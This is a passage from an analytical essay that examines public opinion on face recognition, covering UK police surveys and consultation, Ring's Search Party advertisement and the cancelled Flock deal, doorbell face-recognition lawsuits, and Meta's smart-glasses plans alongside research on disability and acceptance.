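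A survey of 1,000 people could easily miss a change that small. The two surveys measured trust differently, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that steady comfort is consistent with what Bradford and colleagues found.

The steady figure gives little support to the idea that people come to like police face recognition, or turn against it, as it spreads. But most people have barely noticed it. In 2026 only around 10 per cent felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when police use it. In the Home Office survey, only 11 per cent of those who had heard of police use knew of it in their own area.

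People were also comfortable with only fairly specific uses of police face recognition. In the 2020 survey, 19 per cent of British respondents were comfortable with police searching for people who were not on a watchlist, and 24 per cent agreed with police using the technology to track citizens.

### Why the other polls don't form a trend

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2019), which studies the social effects of data and AI, published one of the first British surveys of attitudes to face recognition. About 70 per cent supported police use in criminal investigations, while 7 per cent supported its use in supermarkets and 6 per cent in schools. According to Ritchie and colleagues, 68 per cent worried that the technology normalises surveillance and 55 per cent wanted the government to limit police use. Because so few people supported the everyday uses, liking for them is unlikely to explain support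 for police use. However, shoppers don't choose to have a supermarket scan them, so these results are weaker evidence about face recognition on phones, which people choose to use.

In 2025 the institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 91 per cent thought face recognition beneficial for policing. This does not mean support had risen by 21 points since the earlier survey, because people can see a benefit in something they don't support. Only 2 per cent of the Home Office's respondents saw no benefits in police use, but more than a third did not say they supported it.

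On 5 February 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked almost the same main question as the Home Office and found less support, with 57 per cent in favour and 19 per cent opposed. Its 970 respondents were aged 18 to 75, while the Home Office surveyed people aged 16 and over. Just over half had heard a great deal or a fair amount about police use, twice the Home Office figure from a year earlier. People may have learned more about police face recognition and some may have gone off it, but the surveys also differed in their answer options and in what came before the question. Ipsos first asked only how much people had heard, while the Home Office first had people choose from a list of benefits, including catching criminals and finding missing people, and then from a list of concerns.

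The Ipsos poll weakly suggests that publicity doesn't always reduce support. In London, 73 per cent of respondents had heard a great deal or a fair amount about police use, more than in any other region, and 65 per cent supported it. In the rest of southern England the figures were 47 and 49 per cent. The sample included only 145 Londoners, so the London figures are imprecise. Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026), by contrast, reports a survey in which scepticism rose by 8 per cent in a year.

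### How ministers used the figures

Britain has no law specifically for police face recognition. Forces rely on their general powers under common law and on legislation covering data protection, equality and human rights. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, but forces continued to use the technology.

The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework on 4 December 2025 and published its survey the same day. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, wrote in the consultation's foreword that she was "encouraged by the findings". She saw support for police use "if it is used with the necessary safeguards", and wanted a law that would allow it "at significantly greater scale". The consultation paper reported that two in three people supported police use and that many worried about misuse and mistaken identification. A separate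 Home Office assessment of the options repeated the two-in-three figure under the heading "Public confidence".

The survey is good evidence that most people accept some police use of face recognition, but weaker evidence that they support expanding it, because people can support police use in general without wanting a face recognition van on the high street. None of the published questions covers whether police should use the technology more, or which safeguards would make it acceptable.

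Ministers could have cited better evidence for the vans a few weeks later, when Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reported that 64 per cent supported the plan for 40 new vans and 17 per cent opposed it. The wording probably raised support, since the question said that the vans would "identify wanted criminals". Support was seven points higher than the same people had just given to police face recognition in general.

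### Objections to the questions

Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) objects that the consultation didn't distinguish between searches of stored images, live cameras and officers' phones. The Home Office had explained that the law must cover every possible use. The campaigners answered that some systems intrude on people's rights more than others, and they wanted a ban on live cameras. The Home Office's own survey supports part of their complaint. In it, 36 per cent of respondents said searching stored images was always acceptable, compared with 24 per cent for live cameras looking for suspects and 17 per cent for officers' phones, so a question that combines the three hides these differences.

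One consultation question asked how the framework should protect freedom of expression and assembly, but the civil-liberties group Liberty holds that police should never use face recognition at protests. This is a minority view in the Home Office survey, where 64 per cent accepted live cameras at demonstrations.

Those objections concern the consultation, but the survey's wording has problems too. Its scale has three answers that accept a use and only one that rejects it. The 88 per cent who accepted live cameras for finding suspects include the 29 per cent who said only "sometimes", some of whom may have been thinking only of crimes as serious as terrorism. "Always" and "usually" together come to 59 per cent, which is probably a fairer measure of support for routine use. The scenarios also describe the technology finding a potential match, but none describes the police stopping the wrong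 person.

Opposition also weakened when people were asked about particular crimes. Of the 306 who said police should never use live cameras to find suspects, 54 per cent accepted them for murder cases, and only 30 per cent still rejected them for every offence.

Other pollsters have produced more negative results by asking about the risks. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports an Opinium poll in which more than 60 per cent feared that live face recognition would wrongly implicate them, and almost 60 per cent saw it as a step towards a surveillance state. Someone could hold both fears and still tell the Home Office that they tend to support police use.

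### What has come of the consultation

The government announced its largest expansion of live face recognition in January 2026, while the consultation was still open. Big Brother Watch said many people feared that the decision had already been made, whatever the public thought.

The consultation closed on 12 February, and the government replied on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises legislation covering the police and other public bodies, and cites the survey of 3,920 people as "important context". A new independent body would monitor compliance. It could seek an injunction to stop a force using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police would have to use face recognition proportionately and only where they believe wanted people could be present.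 Shops and other businesses would get a separate code.

In the same announcement, the British government says the consultation highlighted "strong support" for police use. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so it can't measure public support as a random survey can. The government makes its case almost entirely by citing arrests, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and doesn't mention missing people. It evidently sees no need to present police face recognition as a friendly application.

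William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans on 17 November. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. The answers depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

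## Ring's lost-dog search and its Super Bowl advertisement

In February 2026, Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, advertised a feature called Search Party to millions of people during the Super Bowl. The advertisement used a story about a lost dog to show the feature searching many neighbourhood cameras for one target. The British government, by contrast, promotes police face recognition by citing arrests.

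### How Search Party works

Someone whose dog is missing posts its photograph and details in Ring's app and starts a search. Nearby outdoor Ring cameras then search their recordings for a similar-looking dog. Stromberg's *The “Search Party” Backfire* lists breed, size and fur pattern among the things the software compares. If a camera finds a possible match, its owner gets an alert with the missing dog's picture and the camera's footage, and can share the clip or ignore the alert. According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, the search ends after a few hours unless the person who started it confirms they are still looking.

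Ring launched the feature in October 2025 and turned it on by default, so an eligible camera takes part until its owner switches the setting off. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, said in an interview quoted in GeekWire's *What Ring’s Search Party actually does* that the company didn't have to balance the benefits against privacy, because it gave customers "100% control". However, the software searches a camera's recordings before the owner decides whether to share a clip with a neighbour, and people who walk past the camera have no say.

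A false match hardly matters in a search for a dog, because a neighbour only wastes a few seconds looking at the wrong dog. If the same network searched for a person, a neighbour would have to decide from a doorbell clip whether to report a stranger.

The benefit has been modest so far. Ring said in the advertisement that the feature had reunited more than one dog a day with its family. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said millions of dogs go missing in the United States each year. If the number is two million, one dog a day is about one in every 5,500 missing dogs.

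Much of the argument in February concerned other Ring projects, which are easy to confuse with Search Party.

| | Who starts it | What the software looks for | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Party | Someone who has lost a dog | A dog | The camera's owner, and the searcher if the owner agrees |
| Familiar Faces | The camera's owner | Faces near the door | The camera's owner and people who share the account |
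| Community Requests | Local police | Nothing; owners choose the videos | The police, if the owner agrees |
| Planned link with Flock Safety | Police who use Flock's software | Nothing; owners choose the videos | The police, if the owner agrees |

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read number plates, and it operates in more than 5,000 American cities. In October 2025, Flock and Ring announced that police would be able to send Community Requests through Flock's software. Ring says footage from Search Party is not used in Community Requests.

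Familiar Faces is the only one of the four that recognises people, so an owner gets an alert such as "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, the feature is off by default, needs an eligible plan and stores the faces of up to 50 people. When EFF (2025) asked Amazon to promise to always keep it off by default, the company replied only that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces".

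Ring already has software that searches a neighbourhood and software that recognises people, and critics feared that it would combine them. Combining them would take some engineering, and the recognition software, Familiar Faces, works only up to about 13 feet from Ring's sharper cameras and about 6 feet from older ones, so it would miss many people on the pavement.

### The advertisement and the cancelled deal

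Ring broadcast the 30-second advertisement on 8 February. In it, Siminoff said that one post of a dog's photo "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match". The advertisement showed cameras coming on across a neighbourhood and a box forming around a dog with the words "Milo Match". Ring urged viewers to "[b]e a hero in your neighborhood". According to 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*, it is easy to imagine the same system being used to look for suspected criminals or undocumented immigrants.

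The next day, PetaPixel's *People Are Freaked Out by the Ring Doorbell Camera Super Bowl Ad* (2026) reported that some internet users were calling the feature "dystopian", while Jassy called it a "compelling" use of AI. EFF published its criticism on 10 February. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts urged Amazon to give up Familiar Faces and told Jassy that the reaction had "confirmed public opposition to Ring's constant monitoring".

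Doorbell cameras were also in the news because investigators in Arizona had recovered footage from a Google Nest camera at the home of Nancy Guthrie, the missing mother of a television presenter. CBS News' *Amazon ends Flock partnership after backlash over Super Bowl ad* reported that officials had said the camera was disconnected and had no active subscription for storing video. Some of that week's unease may have come from learning that such footage could survive.

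On 12 February, four days after the game, Ring and Flock cancelled their planned Community Requests integration in statements that did not mention the advertisement. Ring (2026) said a review had found that the integration would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and that no customer's video had ever gone to Flock. Flock Safety (2026) said the decision would let both companies serve their customers best.

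The timing strongly suggests that the advertisement played a part. The companies had announced the plan four months earlier and dropped it the week that large numbers of people began complaining about it. *Markey Statement on End of Amazon Ring and Flock Partnership* (2026) connects the decision to the backlash and to the senator's years of oversight. The official reason may also be true, since a company is more willing to drop a slow and expensive project once it becomes embarrassing.

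Ring kept Community Requests. In a statement, it defended them by citing a shooting near Brown University in December 2025. Police asked for footage after the shooting, and seven neighbours sent 168 videos within hours. One video revealed a witness who helped police identify the suspect's car. Ring described this as neighbours coming together in a time of need, much as it had described the search for a dog. It thus presented helping police and helping pet owners as the same kind of kindness. If the claim about friendly applications is right, one would expect this from a company that wanted both to be popular.

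### "First for finding dogs"

Later that month, 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reported on an email Siminoff sent to all Ring employees in early October 2025. TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* quotes the email more fully. Siminoff wrote that he believed the foundation Ring had created with Search Party, "first for finding dogs", would become one of the company's most important pieces of technology. He told employees they could now see a future "where we are able to zero out crime in neighborhoods".

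Ring replied that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about the long-term potential of features that customers control. The company said that no single feature was meant to end crime and that Search Party "does not process human biometrics or track people". Ring's spokesperson added that Siminoff writes such emails knowing they may become public.

This reply describes the present feature accurately but doesn't fully address the concern. Software that recognises dogs can't identify a person, and the quoted passages don't announce a search for people. But Siminoff was writing about a foundation, which would naturally include the cameras that take part by default, the search across a neighbourhood and the alerts that ask owners to share. Ring could keep all of these and replace only the dog recognition. TechRadar pointed out that dogs don't commit crimes, so a version that reduced crime would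 have to search for something else.

The email is good evidence that Siminoff saw the dog search as a step towards fighting crime, but much weaker evidence of plans for any particular product. It also doesn't show that he meant the dog search to make the public more tolerant of surveillance. In the 1950s, Stefan Possony argued explicitly that peaceful atomic energy would make people accept the bomb, whereas the passages from Siminoff are about what the technology could do. If Ring extended the search to people now, Koops would probably not call it function creep, because so many critics are watching for that change.

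### What the audience tests measured

Viewers surveyed by market researchers liked the advertisement very much. In *America's Favorite Super Bowl LX Ads*, by the advertising-testing company System1, Ring came sixth with 4.5 stars. The average was 2.7 for all the Super Bowl advertisements and 2.1 for those with messages about AI. System1 bases its star rating on the emotions consumers report while they watch, including happiness, fear, disgust and anger. The rating gives happiness the most weight and is supposed to predict a brand's long-term growth.

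HarrisX, a polling company, ranked the advertisement even higher. Its nationally representative sample of 9,707 American adults each watched up to five randomly chosen advertisements, and more than 500 people rated each advertisement. Ring scored 91.8 out of 100, second to the crisp maker Lay's at 93.2. HarrisX thought Ring and Google had done well because they showed AI helping people with something familiar, while several advertisements that focused on the technology itself came near the bottom.

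The advertisement's score of 91.8 combines eight HarrisX measures, so it isn't the percentage of people who approved. Somebody who found the advertisement sinister could still rate it highly for clarity or memorability. But the measures also include appeal and the effect on the advertiser's reputation, and Ring would probably not have come second if many respondents had thought worse of the company after watching.

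Both tests measured how people felt about an advertisement in which a family gets its dog back. Someone can enjoy the advertisement and still object to police searching the same cameras, but neither test covered police searches. The respondents also judged the advertisement without an accompanying article explaining who Flock was.

HarrisX assigned the advertisements at random, so the 500 or so people who rated Ring's should have resembled the 9,000 or so who didn't. If HarrisX had also asked everyone about police access to doorbell footage, comparing the two groups' answers would have shown whether the advertisement changed opinion in either direction by more than about six points. The comparison would have understated the effect if many respondents had already seen the advertisement during the game.

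### What happened online

Discussion on Twitter was also favourable to Ring at first. PeakMetrics' *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm* analysed 82,688 mentions of the company from the day before the game onward and classed them as positive, negative or neutral.

| Mentions | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Super Bowl advertisement | 35.2 | 24.4 | 40.4 |
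| About Flock Safety | 4.4 | 61.4 | 34.2 |
| All mentions of Ring | 14.1 | 48.9 | 37.0 |

Posts about the advertisement were more often positive than negative. Over the next few days, the change was mainly in what people discussed. On 7 and 8 February, 60.1 per cent of mentions concerned the Super Bowl. That share fell to 21 per cent on 9 February, when Flock overtook it, and to 9 per cent on 10 February. By 13 February, 40.2 per cent of mentions concerned Flock. Few people may therefore have changed their minds about the advertisement. Critics of Flock and of the police may have joined the conversation as people who liked the advertisement left it.

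PeakMetrics attributes the negative balance almost entirely to Flock, but its own numbers don't support that. Suppose that Flock had made up 40.2 per cent of mentions throughout, which is the highest daily share in the analysis. Negative posts about Flock would then have amounted to

0.402 × 61.4 ≈ 24.7 per cent of all mentions

That is only half of the 48.9 per cent that were negative, so the rest must have come from posts that didn't mention Flock. Some of these had little to do with cameras. One widely shared thread made Ring part of a broader boycott of Amazon and included calls to throw Ring cameras in the trash, cancel Spotify and avoid Starbucks. Calls for boycotts or cancellations appeared in 17.1 per cent of relevant mentions.

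Automated accounts don't explain the anger either. PeakMetrics put their share at 6.2 per cent, lower than for most consumer brands it followed around the game, although their posts got about two and a half times as many retweets. PeakMetrics sells such monitoring to worried brands, so it has an interest in a dramatic story. The figures Stromberg cites from Axios, nearly 50 per cent negative and 14 per cent positive, match the table so closely that they are probably the same data rather than independent evidence.

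Siminoff told Fortune he wasn't sure how much of the controversy on social media had carried over to the wider public. He also thought that people had made up their own account of how the feature works. He has obvious reasons to think so, but the figures support his doubt about social media. Even if only ten million people had seen the advertisement, and each of the 82,688 mentions had come from a different viewer, fewer than one viewer in a hundred would have posted about it. HarrisX's sample is a much better guide to what Americans in general thought of the advertisement.

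Viewers' ratings of the advertisement on Sunday are a poor guide to what they would have thought a week later. The people who posted about Flock knew something that the advertisement left out, and the sponsorship experiments suggest that unpleasant facts can change opinion quickly. A viewer who gave it top marks might have reacted just as badly on Wednesday after reading about police access. Markey's statement that the backlash confirmed public opposition therefore goes beyond the evidence, and so does Siminoff's belief that "a lot of people actually are pretty psyched".

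Hardly any figures seem to be available on how Ring's customers reacted. TechRadar reports that a number of customers returned their cameras but gives no count. Stromberg mentions Reddit users who said they were asking for refunds and people who filmed themselves destroying their cameras. Amazon does not appear to have published sales or return figures, or the share of owners who turned Search Party off. No public poll seems to have tracked the same people's views on doorbell cameras from before to after the Super Bowl.

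The opt-out figures would be more useful if they covered the weeks before and after the advertisement. A low total would be weak evidence of acceptance, because most people never change a default setting and many may not know that this one exists. A sudden rise in opt-outs after 8 February would be stronger evidence of objection than complaints are, because turning the feature off takes more effort.

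### Whether the advertisement cost Flock its cities

*Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 3 March 2026) presents the advertisement as the start of a series of cancelled contracts. The article says Flock lost them because the advertisement had stirred up public feeling, although Flock had nothing to do with the advertisement.

The dates in the same article make this doubtful. At least 30 cities had cancelled since the beginning of 2025, more than a year before the game, and the article does not give the number that cancelled after it. Thirty cancellations in 14 months is about two a month. If the advertisement had an effect, that rate should have risen after 8 February by more than the campaign's existing growth would explain. Councils also take time to schedule a vote, so a decision made in late February may have been in preparation since the autumn.

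The cities did not blame Ring's doorbells or its lost-dog search in their own explanations either. Santa Cruz said that Flock's system had unintentionally let agencies outside California search the city's data, in violation of state law. Flagstaff's mayor, Becky Daggett, had hoped to use the technology but concluded from "community outrage" that residents would not accept it. Windsor, Connecticut, praised Flock, saying its cameras had contributed valuable information to investigations.

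Complaints about Flock's role in immigration enforcement began well before the advertisement. Flock says it has no contract giving immigration agencies direct access to its cameras, and in 2025 it paused pilot programmes with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. But police departments own the data their cameras collect, and Flock acknowledges that it can't stop a department from working with ICE. GeekWire mentions reports that some departments had searched Flock's records on ICE's behalf.

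The advertisement probably brought this dispute to people who had never heard of number-plate readers, which may have made it easier for campaigners to fill a council meeting in March. That is a smaller effect than causing the cancellations, and it is still a guess until somebody compares the dates of council votes with and without the advertisement's publicity. Thirty cities are well under one per cent of the places where Flock operates.

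### Minnesota's bills

Stromberg describes five Minnesota bills as the legislature's response to the advertisement. According to the article's own references, all five date from the 2025 session. Four are unrelated to cameras and deal with children's access to chatbots, health insurers' use of AI, prices set by algorithms, and telling consumers when they are talking to an AI.

The fifth, SF 1120, would forbid the government from making technology companies hand over data on every device in an area, or on everyone who searched for a particular term. Police call these demands reverse warrants, because they start with a place or a search term and work back to a suspect. People could sue for $1,000 for each violation. The state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension opposed the ban in March 2026, saying it would have "extensive negative consequences" for solving complex crimes.

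Searching everybody's data for one unknown person resembles searching a neighbourhood's cameras, so the advertisement may have helped the sponsors explain their bill. But the bill, as Stromberg describes it, concerns data that the government compels companies to produce. It would not stop Search Party or prevent a camera's owner from volunteering a video to the police.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to Ring at the end of February. He called the opt-out confusing and warned of constant surveillance around hospitals, schools and courthouses.

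### The lawsuits over familiar faces

The lawsuits that followed concern face recognition, not the dog search. Charles Sigwalt of Virginia filed a proposed class action against Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. According to the Miami Herald, he has never owned a Ring camera and says Familiar Faces captured his face when he visited friends and family. *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* claims that millions of other Americans "unknowingly had their facial recognition information collected" in the same way. The suit seeks at least $5 million in damages, according to Engadget's *Amazon, Ring sued for alleged privacy violations from facial recognition tools*.

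According to Ring's instructions, Familiar Faces stores the face of anyone the camera sees clearly, although GeekWire describes it as limited to people the owner knows. Once the owner turns it on, the software adds each new face to a "New Faces" tab, where the owner can name it. Ring deletes an unnamed face if the camera doesn't recognise it again within 30 days, so a weekly courier could stay in the library for as long as the deliveries continue. If the owner deletes the courier's face, the camera adds it again at the next visit.

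Ring says it encrypts the face data and never shares it. Unlike Face ID, Familiar Faces stores the data in the cloud rather than on the device. Ring advises camera owners to notify the people whose faces they save and warns that some laws require explicit consent, which leaves owners responsible for complying.

Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that the plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that legislators never authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

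The first argument is hard for visitors to overcome because only the owner's household and Ring can know whose faces are in a library, so a visitor may need the court's help to prove that theirs was among them. The second relies on a gap in legal protection that Ring has widened by choosing where to offer Familiar Faces. The company doesn't offer the feature in Illinois, whose biometric law lets people sue, or in Texas, Portland or Quebec, so people who live where it is available tend to have weaker laws to rely on. Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* lists the claims against Ring as unjust enrichment, intrusion on privacy and violations of a California consumer law.

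Google faces similar suits over its Nest cameras and doorbells. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* explains that when the feature is on, Nest saves snapshots of the faces it recognises in a library that every member of the household can open. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* describes a case brought by Virginia residents in a California federal court. Forkast names two cases, *Fennessy* and *Trevino*, and Baird Holm cites a third, *Morgan*, from 9 July. In early November, SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) still described *Sigwalt*, *Fennessy* and *Trevino* as proposed class actions, meaning no court had yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent everyone else.

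These suits are weak evidence of a backlash in public opinion. A few plaintiffs and their lawyers can start a class action whatever the public thinks, and Familiar Faces would have given them the same grounds even if Ring had never advertised during the Super Bowl.

### Apple's version

SmarterArticles treats Apple as a new entrant because, on 13 October 2026, Apple announced cameras and a video doorbell that work with its Home app and can recognise familiar faces. LG makes the new cameras and doorbell in partnership with Apple, according to TechRadar's *Apple Home is getting a new doorbell, cameras, and smart lock*. MacRumors' *Apple Home* relays a report that Apple's own security camera will follow next year. Apple also announced HomeView, an indoor display. It recognises up to six people, according to Miller (2026) in *Here’s how HomeView’s facial recognition works*.

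The doorbell feature is much older. AppleInsider's *HomeKit cameras to get smart face recognition, Apple TV integration* described it in 2020, when Apple offered it on other manufacturers' cameras. Apple's *Use Face Recognition in Home on iPhone* says the app can recognise visitors whom the owner has named in their photo library. Someone tagged in a wedding album may later hear a speaker announce their name at the front door.

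## Face recognition in smart glasses and the appeal to disability

A speaker that announces who is at the front door is a small convenience for sighted people, but it is more useful to blind people, who would otherwise find it much harder to know who is there. Glasses with a camera could do the same anywhere. Few uses of face recognition are more sympathetic, so if liking one use makes people more accepting of others, this one should have that effect.

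*Up to a Limit?* (Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues, 2018) explains that visually impaired people sometimes don't realise a colleague is nearby, which can be embarrassing, and that not knowing who is around can put them at risk. In an earlier study, 19 visually impaired people said that, for their safety and privacy, they most needed to know how many people were nearby, who they were, how close they were and what they were doing. One of the researchers often checked a wall of staff photographs to remember a colleague's name, which a blind colleague could not do.

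By 2018 almost all new camera-based aids for blind people included face recognition, and several could pick out familiar faces. A blind person can therefore get much of the benefit from a device that recognizes only friends and colleagues. Most of the objections are to glasses that also identify strangers.

### What the glasses would do

Recognising people through glasses would be identification, unlike unlocking a phone. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) describes Meta's design. The camera captures a face, and an app on the wearer's phone converts it into a template and compares that template with all the profiles stored on the phone. If one matches, the wearer gets a name.

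The person in front of the camera has not agreed to face recognition and may not notice it, since the wearer doesn't have to raise a phone. Keeping the data on the phone protects Face ID users because the phone is their own, but with glasses, the data about the person being recognized is on someone else's phone.

As with a watchlist, more stored profiles mean more mistakes. Suppose a wearer sees 200 faces a day, the phone stores 500 contacts, and one comparison in a million produces a false match:

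200 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1 false matches a day

That is one wrong name every ten days. If the app searched 100 million strangers instead, the same error rate would produce 20,000 false matches a day. A sighted wearer can often see that a name is wrong, but a blind wearer has to trust the glasses or ask. Mistakes would therefore cause the most trouble for blind people, who have the best reason to wear the glasses.

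Ahmed and colleagues had to pretend to have such a device in 2018 because headsets could not yet look people up in real time. In 2024 two Harvard students connected camera glasses to a face search service and used them to identify strangers, so the capability exists whatever Meta decides.

### Meta's plan for Name Tag

In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta wanted to add face recognition to its smart glasses, possibly within the year. The company called the feature "Name Tag". According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, it would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant.

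The newspaper had seen an internal document from May 2025 from Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes the glasses. It proposed launching "during a dynamic political environment", when the civil-society groups that Meta expected to attack the feature "would have their resources focused on other concerns". *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* (Roth, 2026) described this as waiting until the critics were distracted.

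The document also described releasing Name Tag at a conference for blind people before its general release. The passages quoted in the press don't include Meta's reason. Meta may have chosen blind people because they have the most to gain from the feature and would be good judges of it. It may also have hoped that sympathy for them would soften the public's reaction. Particle.news' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray‑Ban Smart Glasses* reports that the conference release never happened.

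Meta gave up photo tagging in 2021, citing public concern about face recognition. The passage about timing shows that its staff still expected opposition four years later, so they evidently didn't think phones and photo albums had made the technology uncontroversial. But they were worried about organised groups, which may object to things most people don't mind.

Meta replied that it was still considering its options and had no final design. Particle.news mentions proposals to recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, or people with public Instagram accounts. The first proposal would mostly remind wearers of people they already know, while the second would let them identify many strangers, most of whom opened an account to share pictures and not to be recognised in the street.

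Privacy groups opposed Name Tag outright. EFF called on Meta to abandon it, warning that it would violate the privacy of millions of people and cost the company billions of dollars in legal battles. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the feature a "privacy and surveillance nightmare", according to SAN's *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses*. The suggestion that blind people might get it first did not change these critics' minds. However, Meta had not publicly offered Name Tag as an aid for blind people, so their reaction doesn't show how such an offer would have been received.

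### The code that Meta removed

On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that most of the face recognition system was already on people's phones. Meta had added the code to the app for its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses through routine updates starting in January. More than 50 million phones had the app. The software could turn faces into templates and match them. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also stored faces it did not recognise.

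Horne (2026) pointed out in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that the feature did not appear to be switched on. Andy Stone, a Meta vice-president, called it "purely exploratory" and said the company had reached "no final decision". That may be true, since companies often build things they never release. But few people who installed those updates can have known that they contained face recognition, and Meta would only have needed to activate it. If the company had done so without an announcement, that would have been close to what Koops means by function creep.

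Meta removed the code on 5 June, the day after the report, and denied that the two were connected. The denial is hard to believe, because the code had been in the app for about five months. Like Ring's cancellation of its deal with Flock, the removal came soon after bad publicity, and it is better evidence of what the company feared than of what most people thought. In a readers' poll in Horne's article, 68 per cent chose "Oh hell no!" and 14 per cent would accept glasses that recognised only people the wearer knew. Only 69 people had voted, and they were reading an article about hidden code, so the poll is not a reliable measure of public opinion.

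Name Tag does not seem to have been released since. On 22 September, SmarterArticles still described it as removed. *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2026* (Holt, 2026), a round-up of Meta's product launch that week, highlights virtual-reality glasses, aviator-style Ray-Bans and a video game, but not face recognition. Meta has taken the code out of the app but has not publicly promised to keep it out.

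### Whether people make an exception for disability

Researchers began asking how disability affects opinions of smart glasses when Google Glass was the best-known device. *The AT Effect* (Profita, Albaghli and colleagues, 2016) reports the main experiment; "AT" stands for assistive technology. *Social Tensions with Head-Mounted Displays for Accessibility* (Goodman, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which shares an author with the earlier paper, describes the experiment as a large survey in which people judged someone using Google Glass. In some versions the wearer had dark glasses and a white cane, and in others no visible sign of a disability. The researchers also varied the stated purpose, which was either navigating public transport or checking email.

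People considered the headset more acceptable when they could see that the wearer had a disability, and also when they were told that it was helping the wearer get around. The second result is harder to interpret, because finding a bus and reading email differ in more than their connection with disability. An onlooker might think it rude for anyone to read email on their glasses in company, but not mind anyone using them to find a bus.

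The experiment shows that people are more tolerant of a disabled person wearing a computer in public, but it did not test whether they would let that computer recognise them, because neither task involved identifying bystanders. Ahmed and colleagues came closer to testing this. Two researchers, one visually impaired and one sighted, took turns wearing a Microsoft HoloLens, a bulky headset with cameras, in the cafeteria, a meeting room and the offices of two technology workplaces. A colleague gave people who noticed the headset a questionnaire stating that the wearer probably now knew their name, birthday and exact age, height and weight. The headset actually collected nothing, as the researchers revealed afterwards.

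The 61 people who completed the questionnaire rated how upset they would be if the wearer received various facts about them, from 1 (indifferent) to 5 (very upset). Everyone answered once for a visually impaired wearer and once for a sighted one. Each person rated only one category of information, such as contact details or social media, so each row of the table is based on very few people's answers.

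| Information | People asked | Visually impaired wearer | Sighted wearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 11 | 1.09 | 2.09 |
| Address | 11 | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| Phone number | 11 | 3.55 | 4.36 |
| Relationship status | 15 | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Political or religious views | 15 | 2.53 | 2.87 |
| Course grades | 16 | 3.25 | 3.43 |
| Average of everything rated | 61 | 2.12 | 2.50 |

People were less upset when the wearer was visually impaired, by 0.38 points overall. That difference is small, but far larger than chance would explain. The kind of information the wearer got mattered more. The 11 people asked about contact details minded a visually impaired wearer getting their phone number much more than a sighted wearer getting their name. The wearer's impairment made a larger difference to women than to men, mainly because women were more upset about sighted wearers.

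People who answer both questions in a row may give the visually impaired wearer a better score to seem kind. The results allow a rough check, because the order of the questions depended on who was wearing the headset. People who saw the visually impaired researcher answered first about a visually impaired wearer and gave an average of 2.16, while those who saw the sighted researcher answered first about a sighted wearer and gave an average of 2.50. The 0.34-point difference between these first answers is almost as large as before, so asking both questions doesn't seem to have created it.

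The respondents were unusual in other ways. They were between 25 and 40, 47 of the 61 were men, and they worked in buildings where everyone was an employee or an approved visitor. Somebody who doesn't mind a blind colleague knowing their name may mind a blind stranger on a train knowing it.

### Where people drew the line

The researchers also interviewed nine people, almost all of whom said they did not want to give visually impaired people extra privileges. Most thought a visually impaired person should be able to learn what a sighted person can see, such as who is in the room or what they are wearing, but objected to going beyond that. One interviewee said the device should have the same field of view as a sighted person, because a boss who always knew what people behind them were doing would make everyone uncomfortable.

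Under this principle, it is acceptable for glasses to recognise a friend, as a sighted person would, but not to name a stranger, because sight alone doesn't reveal a stranger's name. One interviewee was happy for the device to remind the wearer about people they had already met, but found it "a bit scary" that it might give information about everybody in a corridor. Several wanted to control what the device could reveal about them.

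Goodman and colleagues ask why a disabled person shouldn't have access to information that a person without a disability can get. This is a strong argument for letting blind people use face recognition to recognise their friends. It would also justify letting them identify strangers once sighted people routinely did so, but it gives no reason to let sighted people start.

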